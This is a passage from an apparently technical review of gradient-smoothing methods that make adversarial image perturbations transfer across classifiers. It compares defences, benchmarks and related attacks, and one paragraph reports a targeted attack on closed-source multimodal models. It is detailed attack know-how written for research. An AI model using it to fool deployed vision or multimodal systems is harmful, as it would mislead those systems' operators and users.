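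Dong and colleagues also varied the length of the Gaussian kernel from 1 pixel, which means no smoothing, to 21 pixels in steps of two. Against the five defences they plotted, success rose with length and levelled off after 15, so they used 15 by 15 kernels from then on. Because σ grows with the length, this experiment varied both the amount of smoothing and the largest shift. If σ was k/3, a 15-pixel kernel halves the strength of stripes that repeat every 12 pixels, and a 21-pixel kernel halves the strength of stripes that repeat every 18. Removing more of the patterns between those sizes apparently neither helped nor hurt the attack much against these defences.

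Dong and colleagues chose this length by attacking some of the same defences, on the same images, as in their main results. An attacker with no access to the victim couldn't tune the kernel like this. But because the curve is flat beyond 15, the choice probably didn't inflate their results much.

More smoothing can reduce transfer. Dong and colleagues used a 7 by 7 kernel against undefended models, on the grounds that these models rely on similar regions of the image. With σ = k/3, that kernel halves the amplitude of stripes that repeat about every five pixels. The supplement to *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which trains a generator network to produce perturbations, reports that transfer fell steadily as the Gaussian kernel grew. Early in training, the generator's perturbations were smooth and transferred best to adversarially trained models. Later, it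 produced strong local patterns that transferred better to ordinary models. Much of the disagreement over the right amount of smoothing may therefore come from differences between the models attacked.

### Costs on the surrogate and in appearance

Smoothing the gradient makes a one-step attack somewhat less effective on the surrogate. With a 7 by 7 Gaussian, FGSM's success rate on the surrogate itself fell from 79.6% to 75.4% for Inception v3, from 72.6% to 68.1% for Inception v4, from 81.3% to 78.9% for ResNet v2-152, and from 64.3% to 63.7% for Inception-ResNet v2. These drops are small considering how many signs smoothing can change. If the gradient's values were independent and σ = k/3, a step smoothed with this kernel would raise the loss only 56% as much as a plain step. Either real gradients have enough coarse structure to lose less, or most FGSM perturbations at ε = 16 raise the loss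 by more than is needed to fool the model.

Adding the kernel to the iterative attacks MI-FGSM and DIM changed their success rates on the surrogate by at most half a percentage point, and all rates stayed above 97%. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can keep raising the loss with coarse patterns until the surrogate makes a mistake.

Smoothing the gradient also changes the perturbation's appearance. Dong and colleagues showed that larger kernels give smoother perturbations. The L-infinity limit doesn't measure this smoothness, since a change of 16 levels counts the same whether neighbouring pixels move in the same or opposite directions. At a normal viewing distance, fine grain partly averages out to the eye, whereas blotches several pixels wide remain visible as texture.

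Cheng and Guo (2020) show an evening phone photograph of a moped on which, they write, TI-MI-FGSM misleads the classifier "while corrupting the image severely". They had a reason to pick an unflattering example, because they were promoting their own attack, which hides its perturbation while removing noise from a photograph. But *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* makes the same complaint about fixed kernels, especially in smooth areas.

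The attack in that paper protects portraits against face-swapping software by perturbing them so that face-recognition networks no longer extract the right identity. To adapt the kernel at each pixel, it uses a filter similar to a Laplacian, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, to measure the local roughness R on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight at a distance of D pixels from the centre, counting the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, is proportional to

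(R · D + 1)/(D + 1)

At R = 1 the kernel is uniform. At R = 0 the weight is 1/(D + 1), so it falls to a half at one pixel and an eighth at seven. The paper describes this as rapid decay, but the outer pixels still contribute substantially to the total because there are many of them. In a perfectly smooth area, a 15 by 15 kernel would give the centre pixel 2.3% of the total weight, compared with 2.9% for a Gaussian with σ = 2.33. The adaptive kernel therefore still applies considerable smoothing where the image is smooth.

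The published comparison doesn't isolate the kernel's effect on visibility. The complete attack used ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five brightness levels, while the competing attacks used 0.05. It also altered the lighting of the face, so it relied less on changes to individual pixels.

### Related forms of smoothing

Several attacks use smoothing at a different point or for a different purpose. In 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, added a smoothness term to the attack's objective. They described the term as a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, but in their formula it is a reward. For a perturbation δ and a uniform 3 by 3 kernel W, the attack maximises the loss plus a multiple of

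Σ |(W ∗ δ)ᵢ|

The smoothness term adds only ε/9 per pixel for a one-pixel checkerboard of +ε and −ε, because neighbouring pixels nearly cancel, but the full ε for a large block of +ε. This term acts on the perturbation, whereas the kernel method acts on the gradient. The term's gradient is W ∗ sign(W ∗ δ), which doesn't depend on the network and pushes each area further towards the sign that already dominates there. The term has no effect at the first step because there is no perturbation yet, while TI-FGSM smooths from the start.

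For attacks on Inception v3, Zhou and colleagues measured the sum as 2.71 × 10⁵ with BIM, 3.72 × 10⁵ with FGSM and 5.35 × 10⁵ with their own attack. FGSM is the better comparison because it and their attack, unlike BIM, move nearly every pixel by the full ε. Their full attack is also designed to change the network's intermediate features, but they tested the smoothness term separately. That term alone lowered the accuracy of all four adversarially trained victims. Among undefended victims, it helped against ResNet v2 but did slightly worse than BIM against Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2. It also weakened the attack on the surrogate.

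This resembles the pattern for smoothed gradients, but Zhou and colleagues explained it without appealing to translation. They argued that networks learn filters that average over neighbouring pixels because these tend to be similar in photographs. Such filters would smooth out a fine perturbation layer by layer but let a coarse one through.

The patch-wise attack of 2020 smooths only the part of a perturbation that exceeds the size limit, so its first step still follows the original gradient at each pixel. In Torchattacks, its default settings are ε = 16, ten iterations and a tenfold amplification of each step. The amplification raises the step from 1.6 levels to 16, so the first step reaches the limit and later steps can exceed it. When a step pushes a pixel past the limit, most attacks discard the excess by clipping, but the patch-wise attack convolves it with a kernel and uses the result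 to move neighbouring pixels.

*SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an attack on models that rate image quality, uses "Gaussian smoothing" in a different sense. It adds random noise from a normal distribution to many copies of an image and averages their gradients. This smooths the model's output as a function of the whole image, without mixing neighbouring pixels. For a linear model, the averaging changes nothing because every noisy copy has the same gradient, whereas convolution with a kernel would change that gradient unless it were already constant across the image. The σ in *SEGA* is the strength of the noise, so it isn't comparable with a kernel width in pixels.

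A method from 2026 comes much closer to the original kernel. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, filter the gradient before momentum and the sign step. They first apply a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the gradient as a sum of cosine waves. They multiply each wave by

(1 − d)ᵖ

and transform the result back. Here d is 0 for a constant pattern and 1 for the finest checkerboard. An exponent of p = 1.5 worked best, and a gradual decline worked better than cutting off all frequencies above a threshold.

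Multiplying the gradient's cosine components by fixed weights is the same as convolving the gradient with a fixed symmetric kernel, provided the gradient is mirrored at the borders. The method is therefore the 2019 attack with a different kernel, though it is justified by the claim that high frequencies carry detail specific to the surrogate rather than by the benefit of averaging over translations. It smooths much less than the 2019 attack. With p = 1.5, it halves the amplitude of patterns that repeat about every four pixels, as does a Gaussian with σ of about 0.7. This is close to the ARES default for targeted attacks, a 5 by 5 Gaussian with σ = 0.67.

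Yuan and colleagues also tested a targeted attack, trying to make a vision-language model describe the perturbed image as if it were a chosen target image. They used three CLIP image encoders as surrogates and ran each attack for 300 steps at ε = 16. An attack counted as successful if another model rated the victim's descriptions of the two images as sufficiently similar. Adding the filter to the rest of their method raised the success rate from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash.

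## How well the perturbations transfer to defended models and other architectures

Smoothing the gradient greatly improved transfer to the defended classifiers of 2019. Later tests found that it helps against some defences, does almost nothing against others, and can reduce transfer to undefended networks, including some transformers.

### Eight defences in 2019

Dong and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images from the 2017 competition on attacks and defences, with ε = 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The surrogates were four undefended networks: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet v2-152. Each attack had the same settings with and without the 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel. The table gives success rates for FGSM and TI-FGSM, which used only Inception v3 as the surrogate, and for DIM and TI-DIM, which attacked all four surrogates together.

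| Defence | What it does | FGSM | TI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ens3 | Trains on images perturbed using a set of three networks | 15.6% | 28.2% | 66.0% | 84.8% |
| Inception v3, ens4 | The same, with four networks | 14.7% | 28.9% | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ens | The same kind of training for a larger network | 7.0% | 22.3% | 45.9% | 78.0% |
| HGD | Cleans the image with a denoising network | 2.1% | 18.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
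| R&P | Resizes and pads the image at random | 6.5% | 19.8% | 51.7% | 81.4% |
| JPEG | Compresses the image | 19.9% | 25.5% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| TVM | Rebuilds the image with small differences between neighbouring pixels | 18.8% | 30.7% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| NIPS-r3 | Third-placed entry in the competition | 9.8% | 24.5% | 63.7% | 83.1% |
| Average | | 11.8% | 24.8% | 61.9% | 82.0% |

The kernel raised the success rate against every defence, but by widely varying amounts. TI-FGSM succeeded almost nine times as often as FGSM against HGD, while TI-DIM was less than one percentage point better than DIM against JPEG compression. DIM's success rates ranged from 46% to 83% without smoothing and were all between 78% and 85% with it. The defences apparently differed mostly in how well they stopped unsmoothed perturbations.

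Adding surrogates helped more than adding the smoothing kernel. With Inception v3 alone, DIM's success rate averaged 20% over the eight defences. Adding the kernel raised this to 41%, while attacking four surrogates without the kernel raised it to 62%. The best single surrogate was Inception-ResNet v2, where DIM averaged 37% and TI-DIM about 61%.

Two of the surrogates, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, have the same architectures as the three adversarially trained victims. An attacker who knew less about the victim's architecture might do worse. This overlap matters less when comparing smoothed and unsmoothed attacks, because both used the same surrogates. Most of the gains from smoothing are far too large to be sampling error with 1,000 images.

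Xie and colleagues' R&P defense puts random resizing in front of an adversarially trained network. It did little better than the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 on its own, and slightly worse against the attacks on four surrogates, so the adversarially trained network probably provides most of the protection in these tests.

### Undefended victims

Dong and colleagues switched to a 7 by 7 kernel for undefended victims. The next table gives the change in success rate from adding this kernel, in percentage points, averaged over all four surrogates. The first column covers transfer among the surrogates, excluding each network's results on its own perturbations.

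| Attack | Other surrogate networks | ResNet v1-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +3.8 | +8.7 | +13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | +2.4 | +9.9 | +12.9 |
| DIM | 0.0 | +9.4 | +11.5 |

The gains were small among the surrogate networks and averaged zero for DIM. For instance, the kernel reduced DIM's success rate from 77.8% to 73.9% when perturbations made on ResNet v2-152 were tested on Inception v4. The gains were larger on VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the kernel raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 50.3% to 63.4% on VGG-16 and from 38.1% to 48.1% on ResNet v1-152.

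The large difference between the two ResNets is odd, since they have the same depth and a very similar design. Image size may explain it. In their standard versions, VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152 take images 224 pixels wide, while the other four networks take images 299 pixels wide. If Dong and colleagues used those versions, they had to shrink the perturbed images for the two victims that gained most. Shrinking weakens a fine pattern much more than a coarse one. In that case, the kernel would have helped because of the resizing, which has little to do with how either network recognises objects.

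These results also don't show whether one perturbation can work well against both defended and undefended models. Dong and colleagues used a wide kernel for the defended models and a narrow one for the undefended models, so they tested the two groups on different perturbed images.

### The effect of an L2 limit

Most of the kernel's benefit for one-step attacks disappeared when Dong and colleagues limited the perturbation's L2 length instead of the change to each pixel. They set the limit to 10√N for N pixel values, which corresponds to a typical change of 10 brightness levels. These are average success rates over the eight defences, with all four surrogates:

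| Attack | L-infinity, no kernel | L-infinity, kernel | L2, no kernel | L2, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.4% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 45.6% | 72.8% | 36.5% | 54.0% |
| DIM | 61.9% | 82.0% | 49.9% | 62.4% |

The sign function, which FGSM uses under an L-infinity limit, is a likely explanation for the FGSM result. Under an L2 limit, a one-step attack normally moves along the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. A weaker starting attack can't explain the result, because the unsmoothed attack did almost equally well under both limits.

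In the 16-pixel gradient from the previous section, the alternation of ±3 determined the sign at every pixel, so the eight-pixel blocks of ±1 had no effect on the sign step until the kernel ¼, ½, ¼ removed the alternation.

An L2 step keeps both patterns in proportion. The blocks have an amplitude of 1 and the whole gradient has a typical size of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, so the blocks make up 32% of the plain step's length. Smoothing raises their share to 97%, a smaller gain than for the sign step, which started with no coarse pattern. Smoothing would improve the L2 step even less if the gradient had more coarse structure. If both patterns were equally strong, for example, the blocks would already make up 71% of the plain step's length.

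In a real gradient, smoothing spreads the few large entries over their neighbours, but an L2 step still makes most of its change in the same parts of the image. The sign function applies the coarse pattern at full strength everywhere, including where the gradient is weak.

For MI-FGSM, the gain under the L2 limit was still 17 points. Smoothing can change the whole course of an iterative search. Without the kernel, the attack may fool the surrogate with fine patterns and search little further, whereas the kernel forces it to find coarse patterns that raise the loss. The L2 results fit this explanation, but Dong and colleagues did not test it.

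### Thirteen models in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested the kernel against a wider range of models, using one set of perturbed images for all of them. They shrank the same 1,000 competition images to 224 by 224 pixels before attacking them. The surrogate was ResNet-50, with ε = 16 and ten steps. Their version of the kernel method adds Gaussian smoothing to MI-FGSM, so its results can be compared directly with those of plain MI-FGSM.

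The targets include four vision transformers or hybrids (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained network, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote among the predictions. NRP is a network trained to clean perturbed images. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the type of model that generates pictures from noise.

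| Model | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with kernel | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.9% | 97.8% | −2.1 |
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 0.0 |
| MobileNet v2 | 53.4% | 46.9% | −6.5 |
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | 38.9% | +1.5 |
| ViT | 14.5% | 15.3% | +0.8 |
| PiT | 22.5% | 16.5% | −6.0 |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 23.2% | −3.0 |
| Swin | 28.1% | 19.0% | −9.1 |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 41.7% | +1.1 |
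| HGD | 17.9% | 25.4% | +7.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 32.5% | +5.1 |
| NRP | 58.5% | 56.6% | −1.9 |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 32.3% | +19.0 |
| Average | 38.3% | 38.8% | +0.5 |

The kernel weakened the attack against undefended victims and strengthened it against defended ones, a difference the overall average obscures. With the surrogate excluded, the average success rate fell from 34.3% to 31.1% on undefended victims and rose from 31.5% to 37.7% on defended ones. Nearly all of the gain came from DiffPure, HGD and randomised smoothing, which remove fine detail from the image or cover it with noise. Against Swin, the attack succeeded about a third less often with the kernel.

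Smoothing reduced the attack's success rate more on MobileNet v2, a convolutional network, than on the transformers PiT and Visformer, and it barely changed the rate on ViT, another transformer. The losses may therefore depend more on the fine patterns that undefended networks share with ResNet-50 than on whether the network is a transformer.

On VGG-16, the kernel added more than ten points in the 2019 results but nothing in 2026. This would make sense if the earlier gain came from resizing, because ResNet-50 and VGG-16 both take 224-pixel images and Wang and colleagues had shrunk the images beforehand. But the surrogates also differed, and the kernels may have too. Wang and colleagues don't state the kernel's size in the paper and leave such settings to their published code. A kernel of the same width in pixels would still be a third wider relative to a 224-pixel image than to a 299-pixel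 one.

The patch-wise attack, which spreads the part of a perturbation that exceeds the limit over neighbouring pixels, showed a similar pattern. Compared with MI-FGSM, it raised the success rate from 13.3% to 38.3% against DiffPure, from 17.9% to 35.3% against HGD and from 27.4% to 35.0% against randomised smoothing. It also did worse than MI-FGSM on PiT (16.9%) and Swin (20.6%). But it did much better than the kernel method on VGG-16 and Inception v3, so spreading a perturbation over neighbouring pixels doesn't always weaken transfer to undefended convolutional networks.

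DIM's random resizing and padding raised MI-FGSM's success rate to 39.7% on PiT and 45.3% on Swin, and to 42.0% on HGD, compared with 25.4% for the kernel. An attack can evidently fool a denoiser such as HGD without smoothing the gradient if it makes the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate in other ways. But the kernel did better against the two defences that add noise, randomised smoothing and DiffPure, where DIM reached only 28.8% and 19.9%.

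The figures for adversarial training look high for a defended model, probably because most of the errors would occur without an attack. Wang and colleagues count every image that a victim mislabels after perturbation, including any it would have mislabelled anyway. I-FGSM transferred worst to the other victims but still scored 39.7% against the adversarially trained network. The network therefore probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the clean images, and the kernel, which scored 41.7%, caused few additional errors. The same reasoning applies to randomised smoothing, where I-FGSM scored 26.2%. If the clean error rate there is about 26%, the kernel increased the attack's real effect from roughly one point to six.

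### TA-Bench and modern adversarial training

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in TA-Bench by using 5,000 ImageNet images that all the victims classified correctly before the attack. They measured the victims' accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The ten networks tested were five convolutional networks, four transformers and MLP-Mixer, which relies on fully connected layers. Each was used in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. The perturbation limit was ε = 8, half the usual value, and each attack ran for 100 steps.

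They also ran each victim with its normal preprocessing, such as resizing and central crop for ResNet-50, which many earlier tests had left out. The attacker didn't know which preprocessing a victim used. When ResNet-50 was the surrogate, the preprocessing raised the victims' average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%, so about 12% fewer perturbations succeeded. An attack designed to survive shifts needs this kind of test because resizing and cropping change how the perturbation lines up with the network's pixel grid.

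Li and colleagues then tried many combinations of ways to vary the input and accumulate gradients. The best combination added random noise to the image, randomly dropped half of the perturbation's patches, applied DIM's resizing, shifted the image by up to three pixels, and used a variant of momentum. Averaged over all ten surrogates, victim accuracy was 42.42% under this combination and 91.58% under I-FGSM. With ε = 16, it was 22.73% and 83.71%, respectively.

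It is unclear how much of this came from the shifts. Li and colleagues listed the ten best combinations in detail, and all ten included noise, dropped patches and resizing as well as random shifts. They don't report what happens when only the shifts are removed. Momentum alone helped little, since MI-FGSM left accuracy at 87.64%. The attacks also shifted the images themselves, so these results don't directly test the kernel.

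The choice of surrogate made a large difference. The best combination left victims with an average accuracy of 32.7% when the surrogate was ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and 35.7% when it was ResNet-50. Inception v3, which Dong and colleagues used for much of their testing, was the weakest of the ten surrogates, at 58.6%. Swin-B, another transformer, was a weaker surrogate than ResNet-50, leaving accuracy at 45.2%.

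Perturbations also transferred better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. In one comparison, Li and colleagues combined the same attack with SGM, a method that takes more of the gradient from a network's skip connections. Perturbations from ViT-B reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks to 28–37%, while those from ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of transformers to 37–48%.

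Neither benchmark tested the kernel on a transformer surrogate. The results could differ from those for ResNet-50, because a transformer's gradient can change abruptly at patch boundaries. A 15 by 15 kernel is almost as wide as a 16-pixel patch, so it would mix gradient values from neighbouring patches at nearly every pixel. Sampled shifts instead move the image across the patch grid, and the attack averages the resulting gradients over its 100 steps.

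None of these methods did much against modern adversarial training. Li and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained models, a ConvNeXt, a Swin and a ViT variant, at ε = 8. The models' average accuracy was 96.25% under I-FGSM and 94.72% under the best combination. The combination left accuracy at 94.17% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 and at 86.37% when it was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Changing how the surrogate was trained therefore lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, while all the random transformations together had lowered it by only 1.4 points with the ordinary ResNet-50.

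These results seem to conflict with the 2019 results, in which TI-DIM fooled adversarially trained victims on about 80% of images. The smaller ε explains part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues used ε = 16 and still found almost no effect from the kernel. The victims' training probably matters more. The 2019 victims had trained on perturbations computed with a fixed set of other networks. Modern adversarial training usually recomputes perturbations on the network itself throughout training, so the network trains on whatever patterns currently fool it. The 2019 victims may have become robust to the fine patterns that undefended networks tend to produce while remaining vulnerable to coarser ones.

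### Image regions or coarse patterns

Dong and colleagues attributed the kernel's success to differences between the parts of an image that defended and undefended networks rely on to classify it. They saw these differences in heat maps made with class activation mapping, which adds up a network's last feature maps, weighting each by its importance for a label.

The maps are too coarse to support much of this argument. The last feature map of Inception v3 has 8 by 8 positions for a 299-pixel image, so each position represents a square about 37 pixels wide. That is more than five times the largest shift in a 15 by 15 kernel. Dong and colleagues also did not show that smoothed perturbations affect different regions.

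The later results don't fit the explanation well either. The kernel reduced transfer from ResNet-50 to Swin and PiT, and hardly changed transfer to an adversarially trained network. If it helped by making perturbations less dependent on the surrogate's regions, it should have helped in these cases too, because these victims work differently from the surrogate.

A simpler explanation is that coarse patterns survive what some defences do to an image. Suppose a network averages blocks of 5 by 5 pixels to reduce noise. Independent noise shrinks to a fifth, and a checkerboard of ±16 shrinks to ±0.64, but a patch brightened by 16 levels throughout stays 16 levels brighter. Real denoisers are more selective, but they too have to distinguish noise from the picture, and most of a photograph's contrast is in coarse patterns. Randomised smoothing doesn't blur the image itself, but a classifier that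 has learned to work with noisy images probably relies less on fine detail, which the noise makes unreliable.

This explains why the kernel helped most against DiffPure and also helped against HGD and randomised smoothing. It would also explain the gains on VGG-16 and ResNet v1-152 in 2019 if those networks received shrunken images. It agrees with Sharma and colleagues' experiments, in which removing high frequencies improved an unrestricted attack only against defended models.

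JPEG compression discards fine detail, yet smoothing helped attacks on it least in 2019. Mild compression may remove too little. With four surrogates, unsmoothed DIM fooled the JPEG defence on 82.5% of images, far more often than it fooled any other defence, so most of those perturbations must have survived compression. NRP, another exception, is meant to remove perturbations, yet in the 2026 benchmark MI-FGSM fooled it more often than it fooled any undefended model, and smoothing made no clear difference. Whether the kernel helps therefore depends on which patterns a defence removes, and is hard to predict just from knowing that the defence processes the image first.

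Dong and colleagues also mentioned that the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to follow shapes that people can see, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. This observation connects the two explanations. Smoothing an ordinary network's gradient brings its scale closer to that of a defended network's gradient but doesn't turn noise into the outline of an object. That may be why the kernel helps so little against strong adversarial training and an adversarially trained surrogate helps more.

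Placing blurs of different strengths in front of the same undefended network could distinguish between the explanations. A light blur should barely change which regions the network relies on. If the kernel's advantage grew with the strength of the blur, the survival of coarse patterns would be the better explanation.

### Problems in comparing attacks

The comparisons also depend on how much computing each attack may use. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks that work without access to the victim model's weights. They criticised the common practice of giving every attack the same number of steps, because a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. In a test of targeted attacks, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with diverse inputs, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both ran for the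 same time.

The kernel should compare well on computing time with attacks that compute many gradients per step, since smoothing takes little time compared with backpropagation. Li and colleagues found that extra gradients can also obscure why an attack works. One attack in their benchmark, variance tuning, adds noise to the image and computes 20 gradients at each step. They compared it and two similar attacks with simple baselines that used the same kinds of random changes and as many gradients. The baselines did better, so the attacks' more elaborate formulas probably did not explain their success.

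Running an attack for more steps doesn't always help. Suya and colleagues found that MIDI-FGSM's success rate in the targeted test rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it long enough. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, however, another attack's success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept rising. An attacker couldn't tell when to stop by watching the surrogates, because the attack fooled all of them almost immediately. The 2019 and 2026 tests of the kernel used only ten steps, and a kernel that does better after ten steps may not do better after 100.

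Suya and colleagues also recommend harder tests, because many attacks succeed almost every time against undefended models at ε = 16. Against an adversarially trained victim, the best and worst attacks in their comparison differed by about 30 points. Testing the kernel also requires varied victims, because it would look much better in tests on HGD and DiffPure alone than in tests on MobileNet and Swin.

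The file format of the perturbed images can affect the result. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG before testing. PNG only rounds each value to a whole brightness level, while JPEG also removes some fine detail, so a comparison based on JPEG files could favour smoothed perturbations even against models with no defence. Wang and colleagues also recommend the newer published weights for ResNets, which are more robust than the old ones, so a model's name alone doesn't identify which version was attacked.

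## Other ways to keep a perturbation from depending on alignment

The kernel method changes the gradient after backpropagation. Most later attacks change the image first, for example by resizing or rearranging it, and backpropagate through that change to the original pixels. They don't need an assumption like equation 8, because the surrogate processes the altered image directly, but they must compute a separate gradient for each altered copy.

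The table compares these attacks on the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. All of them build on MI-FGSM. The average over 13 models includes the surrogate, but the last two columns exclude it.

| Method | What the attack varies | Gradients per step | All 13 models | Undefended victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 1 | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
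| Kernel | Nothing (smooths the gradient) | 1 | 38.8% | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| DIM | Size and padding | 1 | 49.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Scaled copies | Brightness of the whole image | 5 | 47.9% | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| Structure-invariant attack | Each block separately | 20 | 71.1% | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| Block shuffle and rotation | Order and angle of blocks | 20 | 74.0% | 84.5% | 54.3% |
| Elastic warping | Local shape | At least one per warped copy | 74.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
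| Learned combinations | Pairs of operations | 10 | 76.4% | 85.5% | 59.2% |
| OPS | Random operations and noise | 2 to 901 in tests | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

Over ten steps, the kernel method computes 10 gradients per image and the two block methods compute 200. These counts are based on settings from papers on these attacks, and the benchmark's settings may differ. The benchmark doesn't shift the perturbed images, so it measures how much a perturbation depends on the surrogate but not how much it depends on alignment.

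### Size, position and brightness

DIM's random resizing and padding make a perturbation depend less on the object's size, its position in the frame and its alignment with the network's pixel grid. For the same number of gradients, DIM averages 11 points higher than the kernel, which does about as well only on defended models. In *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly found that DIM transferred better to undefended models, while a 7 by 7 kernel did better on adversarially trained ones.

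The "scaled copies" in this attack are darker, not smaller. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as dividing every pixel value by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and averaging the five gradients. This reduces dependence on brightness and contrast. The attack's average score is almost as high as DIM's, even though it doesn't move any pixels.

A high transfer score is poor evidence that a perturbation tolerates shifts. MEF, another attack in the benchmark, samples points around the current image to find a region where the loss stays high. It doesn't resize or rearrange the image, yet it scored 77.5%, higher than every method in the table except OPS.

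Extra copies of the image also make a large difference. DEM resizes several copies by different factors, much as DIM does, and averages their gradients. It scored 68.1%, closing most of the gap between DIM and the block methods without treating any part of the image separately.

### Rotation and scale in polar coordinates

*Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (Xiang, Su and colleagues, 2021) extends the kernel to rotation and scaling. An ordinary convolution can't reproduce a rotation, because pixels far from the centre move further than those near it. In polar coordinates, which describe each pixel by its distance from the centre and its angle, a rotation by 10 degrees adds 10 degrees to every angle, so it becomes a shift that a kernel can average over.

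Scaling is less tidy. Enlarging an image by 5% moves a pixel at distance 20 outwards by 1 pixel and one at distance 140 by 7 pixels. Xiang and colleagues treat small changes of scale as if every pixel moved outwards by the same amount. (Using the logarithm of the distance would have made scaling an exact shift.)

The estimator first smooths the gradient with an ordinary kernel Λₜ, converts the result to polar coordinates (P), smooths it with a second kernel Λ_q, and converts it back:

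G = P⁻¹(Λ_q ∗ P(Λₜ ∗ ∇J(x, y)))

Both kernels are 15 by 15 Gaussians, and the attack still computes only one gradient per step. But it requires a broader version of equation 8, in which the gradient stays roughly in place when the image rotates or changes size, as well as when it shifts.

Xiang and colleagues show that the error is at most c₁c₂, where c₁ limits how much the gradient changes per unit of distance between two images, and c₂ limits the average distance between the transformed images and the original. But they measured neither constant, and c₂ is unlikely to be small. If neighbouring pixels differ by 10 brightness levels, shifting a 299-pixel image by one pixel moves it a distance of about 5,200. A perturbation at ε = 16 has a length of at most 8,300, and perturbations of that size routinely change a network's prediction.

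Their experiments are more informative because they include rare direct tests of how well smoothed perturbations survive misalignment. They computed perturbations on Inception v3 with ε = 16, rotated the perturbed images and tested them on the same network. They counted only images that the network classified correctly when rotated without a perturbation.

| Attack | Not rotated | Rotated 15° | Rotated 30° |
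|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| PGD with both kernels | 100% | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| DIM | 100% | 97.7% | 94.6% |
| DIM with both kernels | 99.9% | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Expectation over transformation | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.4% |

The kernels clearly made PGD's perturbations more robust. DIM did almost as well without them here, even though it never rotates the image during the attack. The kernels helped DIM more under harsher changes. When Xiang and colleagues halved the image's size, rotated it by 30 degrees and shifted it by 20 pixels along each axis, the kernels raised DIM's success rate from 70.7% to 90.0%.

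Expectation over transformation sampled 50 transformations at each of 50 steps and took 56,580 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 566 seconds for DIM with both kernels. Its success rate hardly varied with the rotation angle, as expected of an attack that optimises over rotations. But the rate was low even without rotation, where the other attacks fooled the network almost every time within the same limit. This suggests a weak implementation or poor settings, so the comparison doesn't show that a kernel works better than real transformations.

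They also printed 1,000 perturbed images and photographed them. With the camera rotated by about 15 degrees and the image at 0.8 of its size, Inception v3 correctly classified 15.3% of the images perturbed with DIM. Adding the ordinary kernel cut this to 7.6%, and adding the polar kernel as well cut it to 5.6%. With the camera straight, the three figures were between 10.5% and 11.8%. The ordinary kernel therefore protects a perturbation against misalignment, at least on the surrogate. The further two-point drop with the polar kernel is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 prints.

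The polar kernel also improved transfer. With three surrogates, average success over six defences was 64% for DIM, 68% with the ordinary kernel and 73% with both kernels. Some of that gain may come from heavier smoothing, because the gradient passes through two kernels. Uniform kernels smooth more than Gaussians. On unrotated images, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, switching to uniform kernels raised success against an adversarially trained network from 39.2% to 52.3% but lowered success against the undefended Inception v4 from 69.3% to 48.5%.

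### Moving parts of the image separately

The structure-invariant attack divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid of blocks and applies a random transformation to each. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) uses a 2 by 2 grid, shuffles the blocks and rotates them by up to 24 degrees. Elastic warping stretches and squeezes the whole image by different amounts in different places. The block methods mainly make the perturbation depend less on how an object's parts are arranged, while warping makes it depend less on the parts' exact shapes and the distances between them.

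Shuffling the quarters of an image should help more than shifting the whole image, partly because the shuffled copies should give the attack more varied gradients. As argued earlier, averaging over shifted copies adds nothing if a classifier is exactly shift-invariant. Ordinary networks are already partly invariant to shifts, so shifted copies give partly redundant gradients. But neither convolution nor ordinary cropping makes a network invariant to swapping an image's quarters.

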